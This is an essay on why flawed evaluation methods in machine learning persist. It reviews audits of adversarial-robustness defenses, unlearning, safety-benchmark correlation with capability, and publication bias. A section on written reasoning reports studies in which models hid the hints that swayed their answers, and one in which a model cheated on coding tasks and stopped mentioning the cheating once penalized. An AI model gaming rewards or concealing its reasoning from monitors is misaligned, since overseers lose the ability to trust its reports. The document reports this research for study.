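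For real language models, however, Vafaii and colleagues relied on single-feature probing and the Paris-and-Tokyo kind of editing, the two practical tests on which partly random SAEs had nearly matched fully trained ones. They used the same Gemma 2 model and layer as Korznikov and colleagues. Their design beat all the baselines they evaluated, and it equalled DeepMind's released SAEs at probing with less than a thousandth of the training text. The baselines named in their introduction are other SAEs and a related iterative method, and do not include a linear probe or a partly random SAE. In the introduction, they also cite the 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues as the source of the probing task, but do not mention that SAEs had seldom outperformed other methods on it.

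## Safety methods that failed stronger tests

The researchers who tested sparse autoencoders mostly used ordinary inputs. A defense against attacks needs a harsher test because it has to work on inputs that an attacker has chosen to defeat it. The longest record of such tests is for image classifiers, where the hostile inputs are called adversarial examples. These are pictures altered too slightly for people to see anything wrong, but enough to make the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on the subject by 2021, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021).

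### How a weak defense passes its authors' test

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. The most common version of the test uses small photographs from CIFAR-10, a public collection, and lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Each photograph contains 3,072 colour values, so the number of permitted versions of one photograph has nearly 3,800 digits, and no computer can check them all.

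Testers measure robust accuracy by running an attack, a program that searches the permitted alterations of each input for one the model gets wrong. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly before the attack. If the attack finds altered versions of 30 of those that the model mislabels, the measured robust accuracy is 60%. A better attack might succeed on 80 of them, which would give the same model a score of 10%. The measured score is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the defense look better than it is.

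Most attacks use the model's gradient to decide how to alter the image. Some defenses leave the attack without a useful gradient, so the search fails even though harmful versions of the image still exist. Researchers can cause this unintentionally when they design a defense. They also have a harder job than their critics, because they have to show that no attack will work, while a critic needs only one that does. The fairest test is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defense.

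### Two audits

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They left out two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that made a weaker claim. They also kept to the limits on image changes that each paper had set.

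Seven of the nine defenses depended on obstructing the gradient. Six of these failed completely, with accuracy under attack falling to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, failed partly, with accuracy falling to 55%. These figures are for the defenses alone, although some of the papers had combined their defense with a second method, adversarial training.

The other two defenses both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples while training the model and teach it to label them correctly. The better one classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, and the results did not invalidate the claims in its paper. The other classified 15% correctly, even though the attacks could change each image only about half as much.

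Authors began to test their defenses more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. This second audit covered thirteen defenses from three leading conferences. All thirteen were much less robust than their authors had reported, and most were no better than a baseline model. The team sent its results to the researchers behind every defense. All but one group replied, and every group that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

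Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses for variety and dropped any that seemed to rest on the same idea as another, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of the failure rate for all defenses. But they did not pick the cases after seeing the results. They concluded that the published tests did not support the ideas behind the defenses, but not that those ideas were worthless. Researchers had often tested their own defense with an attack designed for an earlier one, without adapting it.

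By 2025, critics had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That count includes only defenses that someone has tried to test, and testing them is often hard. The team collected 211 papers that presented distinct defenses and shared their code, but after a few hours' work on each, it could run the code from only 46. Most of the code that wouldn't run had outdated software or missing instructions, which don't show that a defense is ineffective. Researchers also get little credit for defeating a single defense, so critics tend to publish their results in batches of eight or more.

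### A standard test and a public leaderboard

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) set out good practice for testing a defense, but some researchers who tried to follow it still overestimated how robust their defenses were. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) thought this was because every test still needed manual tuning. They built AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings, so anyone can use it and get comparable results.

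Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr's team argued in the same year that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The two positions are compatible because an automated test can expose a bad defense even though passing it doesn't prove that a defense is good.

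The organizers of RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched, run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves instead of leaving the evaluation to the researchers who built the defense. If an outsider finds a more effective attack, the organizers list the lower score as well. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on outsiders to submit evaluations, and too few did. By 2021 RobustBench had more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 of the models for download, which made it easier to test new attacks beyond the same two well-known models.

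Researchers widely adopted AutoAttack as a test, although no one required it the way medical journals require trial registration. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing on AutoAttack an "unwritten rule" for new defenses.

The leaderboard is reliable partly because it excludes models that give an attack no gradient, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem for each image they receive. Croce and colleagues knew of no standard test that worked well for these types. AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that do qualify. It measured one model's robust accuracy at 18.5%, but warning signs in its results led the organizers to run a simple extra test, which lowered the score to 7.4%.

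### Whether the pattern continued

Many failures since 2020 have involved the kinds of defense that RobustBench excludes. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examined nine defenses that adjust the image or the model for each input. Five had robust accuracies well below 50% on CIFAR-10, which made them less robust than good ordinary models.

Another group of defenses uses a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators, to clean each picture before the classifier sees it. The paper introducing DiffPure, the best known of these, reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. A later evaluation put it at 45.83%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), so the defense still gave some protection. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure scored 0% on a different test, which allows changes outside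 the usual limit. *TARO* also proposes a newer defense of the same type that did far better on that test, but this result, too, comes from the defense's own authors.

In 2024 two researchers introduced a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines a model's predictions for many noisy copies of an image. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. They also showed that when an attack tried to make the model classify an image as a cat, for example, the changes looked somewhat like a cat to people, as often happens with models that are robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, confirmed accuracy on attacked images of about 62% for CIFAR-10 and 48% for the harder CIFAR-100. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defense, reduced these figures to 11% and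 14%.

The researchers also checked the original test. They altered the model so that every image was certain to have a harmful version nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one only 60% of the time. This check resembles the randomization test for saliency maps because in both, researchers know in advance what a sound method should find.

The first version of the critics' paper had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the defense's stated limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two inventors, found the bug, and the critics corrected their results and thanked him. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version, which also includes results from a second team that had been testing the defense separately. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that machine learning conferences have no formal channel for such exchanges.

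Zhang and colleagues noted that the defense mostly combined ideas that had failed before. They thought that after so many failures, anyone proposing a new defense should have to provide much stronger evidence. But they did not think past failures were a reason to avoid old ideas. Adversarial training, the most durable defense so far, revived an approach that earlier researchers had wrongly dismissed.

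Some authors still lead with results that fall short of this. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) describes a defense for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports an average robust accuracy of 81% on 13 image datasets, compared with 33% for the best earlier defense. But in the same results, the defended model's accuracy on unaltered images averages only about 60%. Robust accuracy is accuracy after the worst change an attacker is permitted to make, and it can't be higher than accuracy on unaltered images because the attacker can always leave an image alone. The 81% must therefore be at least about 20 points too high.

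Su and Balogh identified the cause themselves. Their method exploits a flaw in the standard attack. They report that the method still outperforms other defenses when they fix the flaw, and keeps "nontrivial robustness" against adaptive attacks. Those results are better evidence for the defense than the 81% figure.

Attackers can target AI agents that browse the web by putting a doctored picture on a page, such as a shop's. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two simple defenses, compressing the picture and adding noise to it. Both partly worked against an attacker who did not know about them, but lost most of their effect against one who did.

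Researchers in a neighbouring field have made the same mistake with defenses meant to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's training images, such as photographs of faces. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had changed their defenses but kept testing them with fixed attacks, so the tests overstated how much privacy the defenses provided.

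Researchers are still developing better tests. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that researchers often compare attacks using different models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. They built a benchmark that ranks attacks under equal conditions. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) introduces probes during training and reports weaknesses that standard evaluation misses, including in defenses with mathematical guarantees.

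Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, write that even the "toy" problem of making models robust to small image changes remains largely unsolved. They argue that safeguards for language models are harder still to define, build and evaluate, and that some work less well than their original tests suggested.

### Removing knowledge from a model

Developers sometimes want a trained model to lose something it has learned, such as a copyrighted book or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. This task is called unlearning, and its original goal was to make the model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular training example. Rando and colleagues note that exact solutions to that version of the problem exist. But knowledge of a dangerous subject is spread over many documents, and much of it overlaps with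 ordinary biology, so it is hard to say what a model without that knowledge would look like.

Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model about the subject it was meant to forget. If it gets 25 out of 100 four-option questions right, no better than guessing, the method passes. But Rando and colleagues cite four studies from 2023 and 2024 showing that a model's inability to produce information does not reliably prove that the information is gone from its weights. Other research found that unlearning can damage unrelated abilities or make private data easier to extract.

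How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, suppressing an answer may be enough to stop most users. Suppression gives much less protection once the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then modify the model. Unlearning's proponents had hoped to keep the knowledge from all attackers, including those who had the weights. Rando's team concluded in a 2026 ICML paper that measuring success was still hard and needed careful tuning for each situation.

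### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A safety benchmark can also mislead without any attacker, if its scores rise only because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined results from several standard ability tests into one capability score for each of dozens of language models, then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

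Ren and colleagues found that calibration results can follow general ability because of the measure used. The Brier score, a common measure, followed general ability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better because it is right more often.

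A benchmark can be useful despite a close correlation, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason. But it is a mistake to credit safety research with an improvement that ordinary progress would have produced anyway. Developers still reported TruthfulQA after this criticism. For example, the research institute Ai2 included it in its report on the OLMo 2 models at the start of 2025, but avoided this mistake by giving a separate score for safety.

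### Written reasoning as an explanation

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasoning that many language models write out before answering accurately describes how the models reached their answers. In one experiment, they gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

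Newer models trained to reason at length also omit some of what influences their answers from their written reasoning. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

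Developers reasonably reply that a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but that a long and difficult task is harder to complete that way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from several leading developers, make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommend monitoring the written reasoning as one safeguard among several, and warn that changes in training could make it less informative.

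Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found experimental support for this limited use in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when the team penalized the model for writing plans to cheat, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. So while a written plan to cheat is strong evidence, its absence is much weaker evidence of honesty. The paper therefore advises developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning during training, even though this leaves some unwanted text in place.

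## When it is reasonable to keep using a method that failed

A method with known gaps, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, can be worth keeping because it catches some problems that other methods miss. Keeping a method can also be reasonable when nobody is sure why it failed, or when researchers would learn nothing more about it if everyone stopped using it.

### What a failed test leaves open

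In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists cannot test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction from it, they also have to make assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other theories. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He argued that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

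The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives the example of a theory that predicts a thread will break under any weight above one pound. Someone hangs a two-pound weight on the thread, and the thread holds. The theory may be wrong. But there may also be a magnet hidden in the ceiling, the thread may be damp and therefore stronger, the scales may be faulty, or the observers may have misreported the result.

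When an AI method fails a test, the method may not work, the experimenters may have set up the test badly, or the score may not measure what matters. Critics of the 2018 saliency test blamed its choice of images. DeepMind's team suspected that its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had been trained on too few chats. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients were not a ground truth for judging attention weights.

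A poor measure can lead most of a field to give up a correct idea. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that hardly shows *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium now known to be the main cause. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain.

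Blaming something other than the theory for a failed prediction has a mixed record. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Their calculations of where that planet should be led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it does not exist. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

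The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1990 that people draw much too strong conclusions from Duhem and Quine. People can always find a way to rescue a theory, but not every rescue is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, for Quine, the rules of good reasoning are themselves beliefs that people can revise, so appealing to them does not settle which rescues are reasonable. This is a serious problem for a general theory of knowledge, but it matters less in machine learning, where the two sides usually accept the same rules and can often test an excuse for a failure directly, as DeepMind's team did by training its SAEs on chats.

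### Repairs that predict something new

Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than each theory alone. The theories in a programme share a hard core of central claims, surrounded by a "protective belt" of extra assumptions that researchers adjust when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme is progressive if its new versions predict things that earlier versions and rival programmes did not, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if its repairs predict nothing new, or if the new predictions fail.

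By this standard, the unseen planet was a good repair for Uranus because astronomers could look for the planet, and they found it. The repair for Mercury also made a new prediction, but it was false. A repair that predicts nothing is worse, because no result can count against it. Defenders of vitamin E who blamed the synthetic form could have made this excuse a prediction by saying how large a benefit a trial of the natural form would find. Similarly, anyone who thinks SAEs lost because harmful intent is not a simple concept should be able to name, before the next comparison, some concepts on which SAEs will win.

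Lakatos thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, because it might recover. But he thought its supporters must not deny its poor record, and wrote that the rival sides' scores "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times". He also thought that journals should reject papers that only restate the position or explain away contrary evidence, and that research foundations should refuse to fund such work.

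Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend saw a dilemma here. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may continue as long as they admit the poor record, the standard forbids almost nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters contain no answer, and the problem is still open. The encyclopedia also describes an embarrassing case in which a colleague named Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued in 1974 that attempts to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment were degenerating. In 1987, Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the stronger one.

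### How far a failure should lower confidence

Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a single failure should lower confidence in a method, if people are willing to put numbers on their beliefs. Lakatos's standard doesn't give an amount. Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 60% chance of being useful for some task. Suppose also that a useful method fails a certain test 30% of the time, and a useless one fails it 90% of the time. Of 100 such methods, 60 would be useful and 18 of those would fail, while 40 would be useless and 36 of those would fail. Only 18 of the 54 failures come from useful methods, so if the method fails, the researcher should lower the 60% to about 33%.

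A useless method is three times as likely to fail as a useful one, so each independent failure divides the odds that the method is useful by three. The odds start at 3 to 2 and fall to 1 to 2 after one failure, 1 to 6 after two, and 1 to 18 after three, which is a probability of about 5%. People who start with different beliefs will disagree for a while, even if they all reason correctly.

| Belief before any test | After one failure | After two | After three |
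|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 33% | 14% | 5% |
| 30% | 13% | 5% | 2% |

A failure is weaker evidence against a method if the test itself was poor. If even a useful method would fail the test 60% of the time, one failure lowers the researcher's belief that the method is useful only from 0.6 to 0.5. A defender can fairly argue that the test was poor, but should support the claim, for example by showing that methods known to work also fail the test.

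The fall to 5% assumes that the three tests are independent. Suppose instead that they all use the same dataset, which has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that makes every method fail. Without the flaw, a useful method fails each test 12.5% of the time and a useless one 87.5%. Counting the chance of a flaw, each test still has the original failure rates of 30% and 90%. After three failures the researcher's belief is about 29%, hardly lower than after one, because the flaw would explain all three. Failures are more convincing if they come from different datasets, models and teams.

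A success is stronger evidence than a failure in this example, because useful methods pass 70% of the time and useless ones only 10%. One pass after one failure would raise the probability that the method is useful from 33% to 78%. But this calculation holds only if the researchers report every test. If they run ten independent tests and publish only a success, the published success is weak evidence, because a useless method has a 65% chance of passing at least once.

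### What a mistake would cost

Whether to use a method also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose the researcher whose belief has fallen to 1/3 wants ideas about why a model makes errors. A useful method would save her ten hours, and a useless one would waste two. On average she gains 10 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 2 hours, so she should use it. The method is worth using while her belief is above 2/12, or about 17%, and three independent failures would bring it below that.

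Now suppose a company wants to use the same method to decide whether a model is safe to release. A useful method would save the company some time on other checks, but a useless one could lead it to release a dangerous model, which it considers 50 times as bad as the saving is good. It should then rely on the method only if its belief that the method is useful is above 50/51, or about 98%. A belief of 1/3 is far too low, and so was the original 0.6, before the method had failed any test. The company could accept a much lower threshold if it used the method only as an additional alarm and kept all its other checks, because a missed warning would then leave it no worse off than if it didn't use the method.

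### What a field gains from people who persist

After Palmer's study, few researchers were looking for stomach bacteria, so few could discover the mistake. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a study of a computer model in which a community can keep a mistaken belief for the same reason. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with the example of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence in the new drug. In every round, each gives the drug they prefer to 1,000 patients, then updates their confidence by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

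Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. If they all stop because of unlucky results, no one learns that the drug was better. Zollman found that this happened more often when every doctor saw everyone's results than when each saw those of only two colleagues. With fewer contacts, a misleading result reached fewer doctors at once, and someone was more likely to keep prescribing the new drug until better evidence came in. But agreement took longer. Strong initial opinions can protect a group in a similar way. Doctors who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree, though, so the group benefits only if the disagreement is temporary.

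Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with a wider range of settings and found that limiting contact rarely helped. With ten doctors, it improved accuracy by less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and not at all when the drug worked 52.5% of the time or more. With 100 doctors and the original success rate of 50.1%, groups in full contact chose the better drug in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups in which each doctor had two contacts always chose it, but needed 1,977 rounds. Limiting contact helped substantially only when the drugs were almost equally good, the group was small and each doctor treated few patients per round.

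This objection is mostly about restricting communication. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that groups benefit from a period of disagreement in all the models they discuss. For hard problems, they would rather have stubborn or exploratory researchers, who keep investigating both options, than have researchers share less. They also warn that the models are so simplified that it is unclear which real communities they describe.

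Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that diversity matters little when a problem is easy. He reports that the models' broad predictions are consistent with laboratory experiments, in some of which groups solved problems better when their members knew less about each other's attempts. But he adds that some ways of preserving diversity can split a community into opposing camps. There may also be too few volunteers, since whoever tries the less promising option bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. People may even help a group without meaning to, as *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* includes simple behavioural inertia among the mechanisms that can keep alternatives in use.

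The models support some persistence in AI research, but not widespread routine use. It took only a few people to revive adversarial training and the study of single neurons after researchers had largely dismissed them. The doctors in the model help their colleagues because they record how their patients do and share the results. A researcher who prints a saliency map next to each diagnosis without checking whether it is faithful to the AI model adds almost nothing to what others know about saliency maps. Even careful work helps little if nobody hears of it. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but could not get his results published.

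The motives of those who persist matter too. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members of a group only want to persuade the others. In that model, groups that communicate more do better, so critics and defenders of a method should see each other's results.

### Four questions to ask

Readers can often distinguish justified persistence from the other kind by asking four questions about a paper:

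1. Have the researchers narrowed their claim to what the evidence still supports?
2. Do they cite the critique and report what it found?
3. Have they compared the method with the simple baseline it failed to beat?
4. Did they name, in advance, a result that would make them stop using it?

Researchers who narrow their claim and describe the critique accurately meet Lakatos's demand for an honest public record. Comparing the method with a baseline gives other researchers new evidence about it. Agreeing in advance on a result that would make them drop the method prevents the researchers from inventing a new excuse after every failure, but that result has to be specific. For example, a hospital team could agree to drop its saliency maps if doctors who see them diagnose 200 scans no more accurately than doctors who see the scans alone.

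DeepMind's team did well on the first three questions in its work on SAEs, but did not name a result that would make it stop using them as a tool. The introduction to Vafaii and colleagues' paper on a new SAE design falls short on the second and third questions.

The questions should be applied more strictly when more is at stake. Someone who uses a method only to get ideas can reasonably do without a stopping result. A company that relies on a method to show that a model is safe should be able to answer yes to all four questions. It should also have direct evidence that the method works, because researchers can be honest about a method that is useless.

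## Careers and peer review in machine learning

Readers can't take a negative result into account if nobody writes it up or if they never come across it, and both can happen in machine learning. Researchers build their careers mostly on papers that introduce something new, and the conferences that publish those papers have few ways to correct them.

### When negative results go unpublished

If a study's result affects whether it gets published, a false claim can look true even though every published study is honest. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests one claim repeatedly. The tests sometimes support a false claim by chance or fail to support a true one. All positive results are published, but only a fraction of negative ones are. Readers update their beliefs by Bayes's rule as if they had seen every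 test, until they are confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

If researchers run 2,000 tests of a false claim and 5% come out positive by chance, they get 100 positive results and 1,900 negative ones. If all the positive results but only 5% of the negative ones are published, readers will find 100 results for the claim and 95 against it. About 51% of the published results then support the claim, even though 95% of all the tests contradicted it.

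Readers who see this nearly even split will come to believe the claim, because a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. If the tests detect a true claim 80% of the time, a positive result is 16 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false (80% against 5%). A negative result is 4.75 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true (95% against 20%). Together, one positive and one negative result multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16/4.75, or about 3.4. A reader who starts at even odds and sees six of each ends up with odds of more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of a false claim.

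Nissen and colleagues found that many false claims become accepted when negative results are less than 20–30% as likely as positive ones to be published, with the exact threshold depending on how much evidence the community demands. The threshold is higher if the tests make more errors. Demanding more evidence doesn't necessarily help, because when too few negative results are published, the published evidence supports the false claim on average, and more of it makes readers more confident in that claim. The problem is worse if researchers try several analyses and report the best one. If this makes 25% of tests of a false claim come out positive while readers assume 5%, false claims can become accepted even when every negative result is published.

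Real publication rates can be below that threshold. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the FDA, in which 37 of the 38 trials with positive results were published as positive. Of the 24 with negative results, only 3 were published as negative, and another 5 were published in a form that made them look positive. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* describes a review of 1,915 articles on possible markers of how a cancer will progress, of which fewer than 1.5% were purely negative. That figure is harder to interpret, since nobody knows how many negative results the researchers obtained.

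Journals are only partly responsible for the shortage of published negative results. Several studies cited by Nissen and colleagues attribute much of it to researchers who never write up their negative results, perhaps because they expect a rejection or think the paper would do little for a job or grant application.

In the model, far fewer false claims become accepted if negative findings get easier to publish as a claim becomes more widely believed. This may happen because editors find the negative findings more surprising by then. However, it also means that most refutations arrive after a claim has become popular. This seems to have happened with a theory in evolutionary ecology that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates. The first papers all reported strong effects, and negative findings appeared in growing numbers only later.

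### When output decides careers

Selective publication can also influence which research methods spread. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives. Careful work takes longer, so careful labs run fewer studies. In the model, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones. The table applies the model's formulas to two labs that are equally good at detecting true hypotheses.

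| | Careful lab | Hasty lab |
|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses that test positive | 5% | 20% |
| Studies per 100 rounds | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| Papers per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of those papers that are wrong | 36% | 69% |

The hasty lab publishes about two and a half times as many papers. In each round of the simulation, an old lab closes and a productive one founds a new lab, which copies its founder's methods with small random changes. Effort declines over the generations until about two thirds of the tests of false hypotheses come out positive, even though nobody in the model cheats or tries to cut corners.

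Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat published studies. Every replication got published and earned half as much credit as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, and making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline. Some careless labs escaped a failed replication by luck. These labs had the most papers, so new labs copied them.

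*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an error in the original simulation that did not change its main conclusion. Kohrt rebuilt the simulation from its written description and discovered that the original program had ignored changes in each lab's tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, labs briefly do almost nothing but replications, because these are an easy source of papers. Effort keeps falling during this phase, until careless new findings become an even easier source.

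Smaldino and McElreath also looked at real research, collecting 44 reviews, published from 1960 to 2011, of studies in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. This showed no sign of improvement over the decades, even though Cohen had warned in a much-cited 1962 article that most psychology studies were too small to detect the effects they were looking for. The model predicts that such a flaw would persist, but it could also have persisted because large studies are expensive and many researchers misunderstand statistics.

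Both models leave out a lot. Nissen and colleagues treat a claim as either true or false, whereas an explanation method may work for one task and fail for another. They also assume that researchers keep testing a claim until they settle it, although people lose interest in many false claims. Smaldino and McElreath count every new finding as equally valuable, but they acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge the quality of a candidate's work, and that this may be enough to protect standards in some fields. A follow-up paper, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019), examines how common or prestigious negative results would have to be to slow the decline.

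Neither of the two 2016 models includes extra credit for overturning a famous result, even though doing so can make a researcher's career. The models are also better at explaining how a weak method becomes established than why people keep using it after a public refutation.

### Conferences that rarely correct papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which lack several of the tools that journals use to correct mistakes. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, these conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after accepting it, and no way for anyone to attach a correction. Nobody can make authors withdraw a paper, and they seldom do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake. By contrast, the journal that published the simulation of competing labs later printed Smaldino and McElreath's *Correction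 to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023), which identifies the coding error and the figure it affected.

Reviewers can't be expected to catch every flaw before publication. They have a few weeks, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. Reviewers are unpaid, and some review only because the conference requires it of people who submit papers. The best may get free registration. A conference can reject careless reviewers' own papers, but it seldom does.

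The number of submissions to NeurIPS has grown about tenfold in less than ten years, much faster than the number of qualified reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, of which the conference accepted 5,290, or about 25%. Some authors had complained that they could not answer objections raised late in the process. The chairs replied that letting every author respond would add weeks to the schedule, which the fixed conference dates did not allow.

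A critic who finds a mistake after publication has to choose where to report it, and some decide that a paper isn't worth the trouble. One researcher noticed that a new training algorithm's inventors had not properly tuned the standard algorithm. The researcher said that the field would not value a publication about the problem, and described it only on Twitter.

Checking whether a baseline was well tuned can affect a whole line of research. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, describe an algorithm for assigning several labels to one item. Researchers adapted it to a new task but kept its old settings, and later teams compared their methods with this poorly tuned version. When someone finally tuned it for the task, none of the later methods improved on it.

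Other corrections are public but hard to find. Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, comes from a 2014 paper by Le and Mikolov with nearly 14,000 citations. Mikolov has said that the results contributed by Le could not be reproduced. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

Critics can also post on OpenReview, the website where ICLR publishes its reviews, but few people read the comments there, and the comments do not change the record. Schaeffer argued there that a paper submitted to ICLR 2025 had suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, recommended rejection. The conference overruled the area chair and selected the paper for special attention.

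The outcome of a debate on social media may depend more on how many followers each side has than on the evidence, and researchers who don't use social media miss the debate. The criticized authors also have an advantage, since their paper has passed peer review and the criticism has not. They can deny the problem until people lose interest. But an unreviewed accusation can damage the reputation of someone whose work is sound.

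Some critics publish in smaller peer-reviewed venues. A reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples, published in the online journal *Distill*, has 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues give this as an example of low visibility, but rebuttals in prestigious journals may do little better. In fisheries research, the average rebuttal had about 3% as many citations as the average criticized paper, so a bigger venue might help less than its supporters expect.

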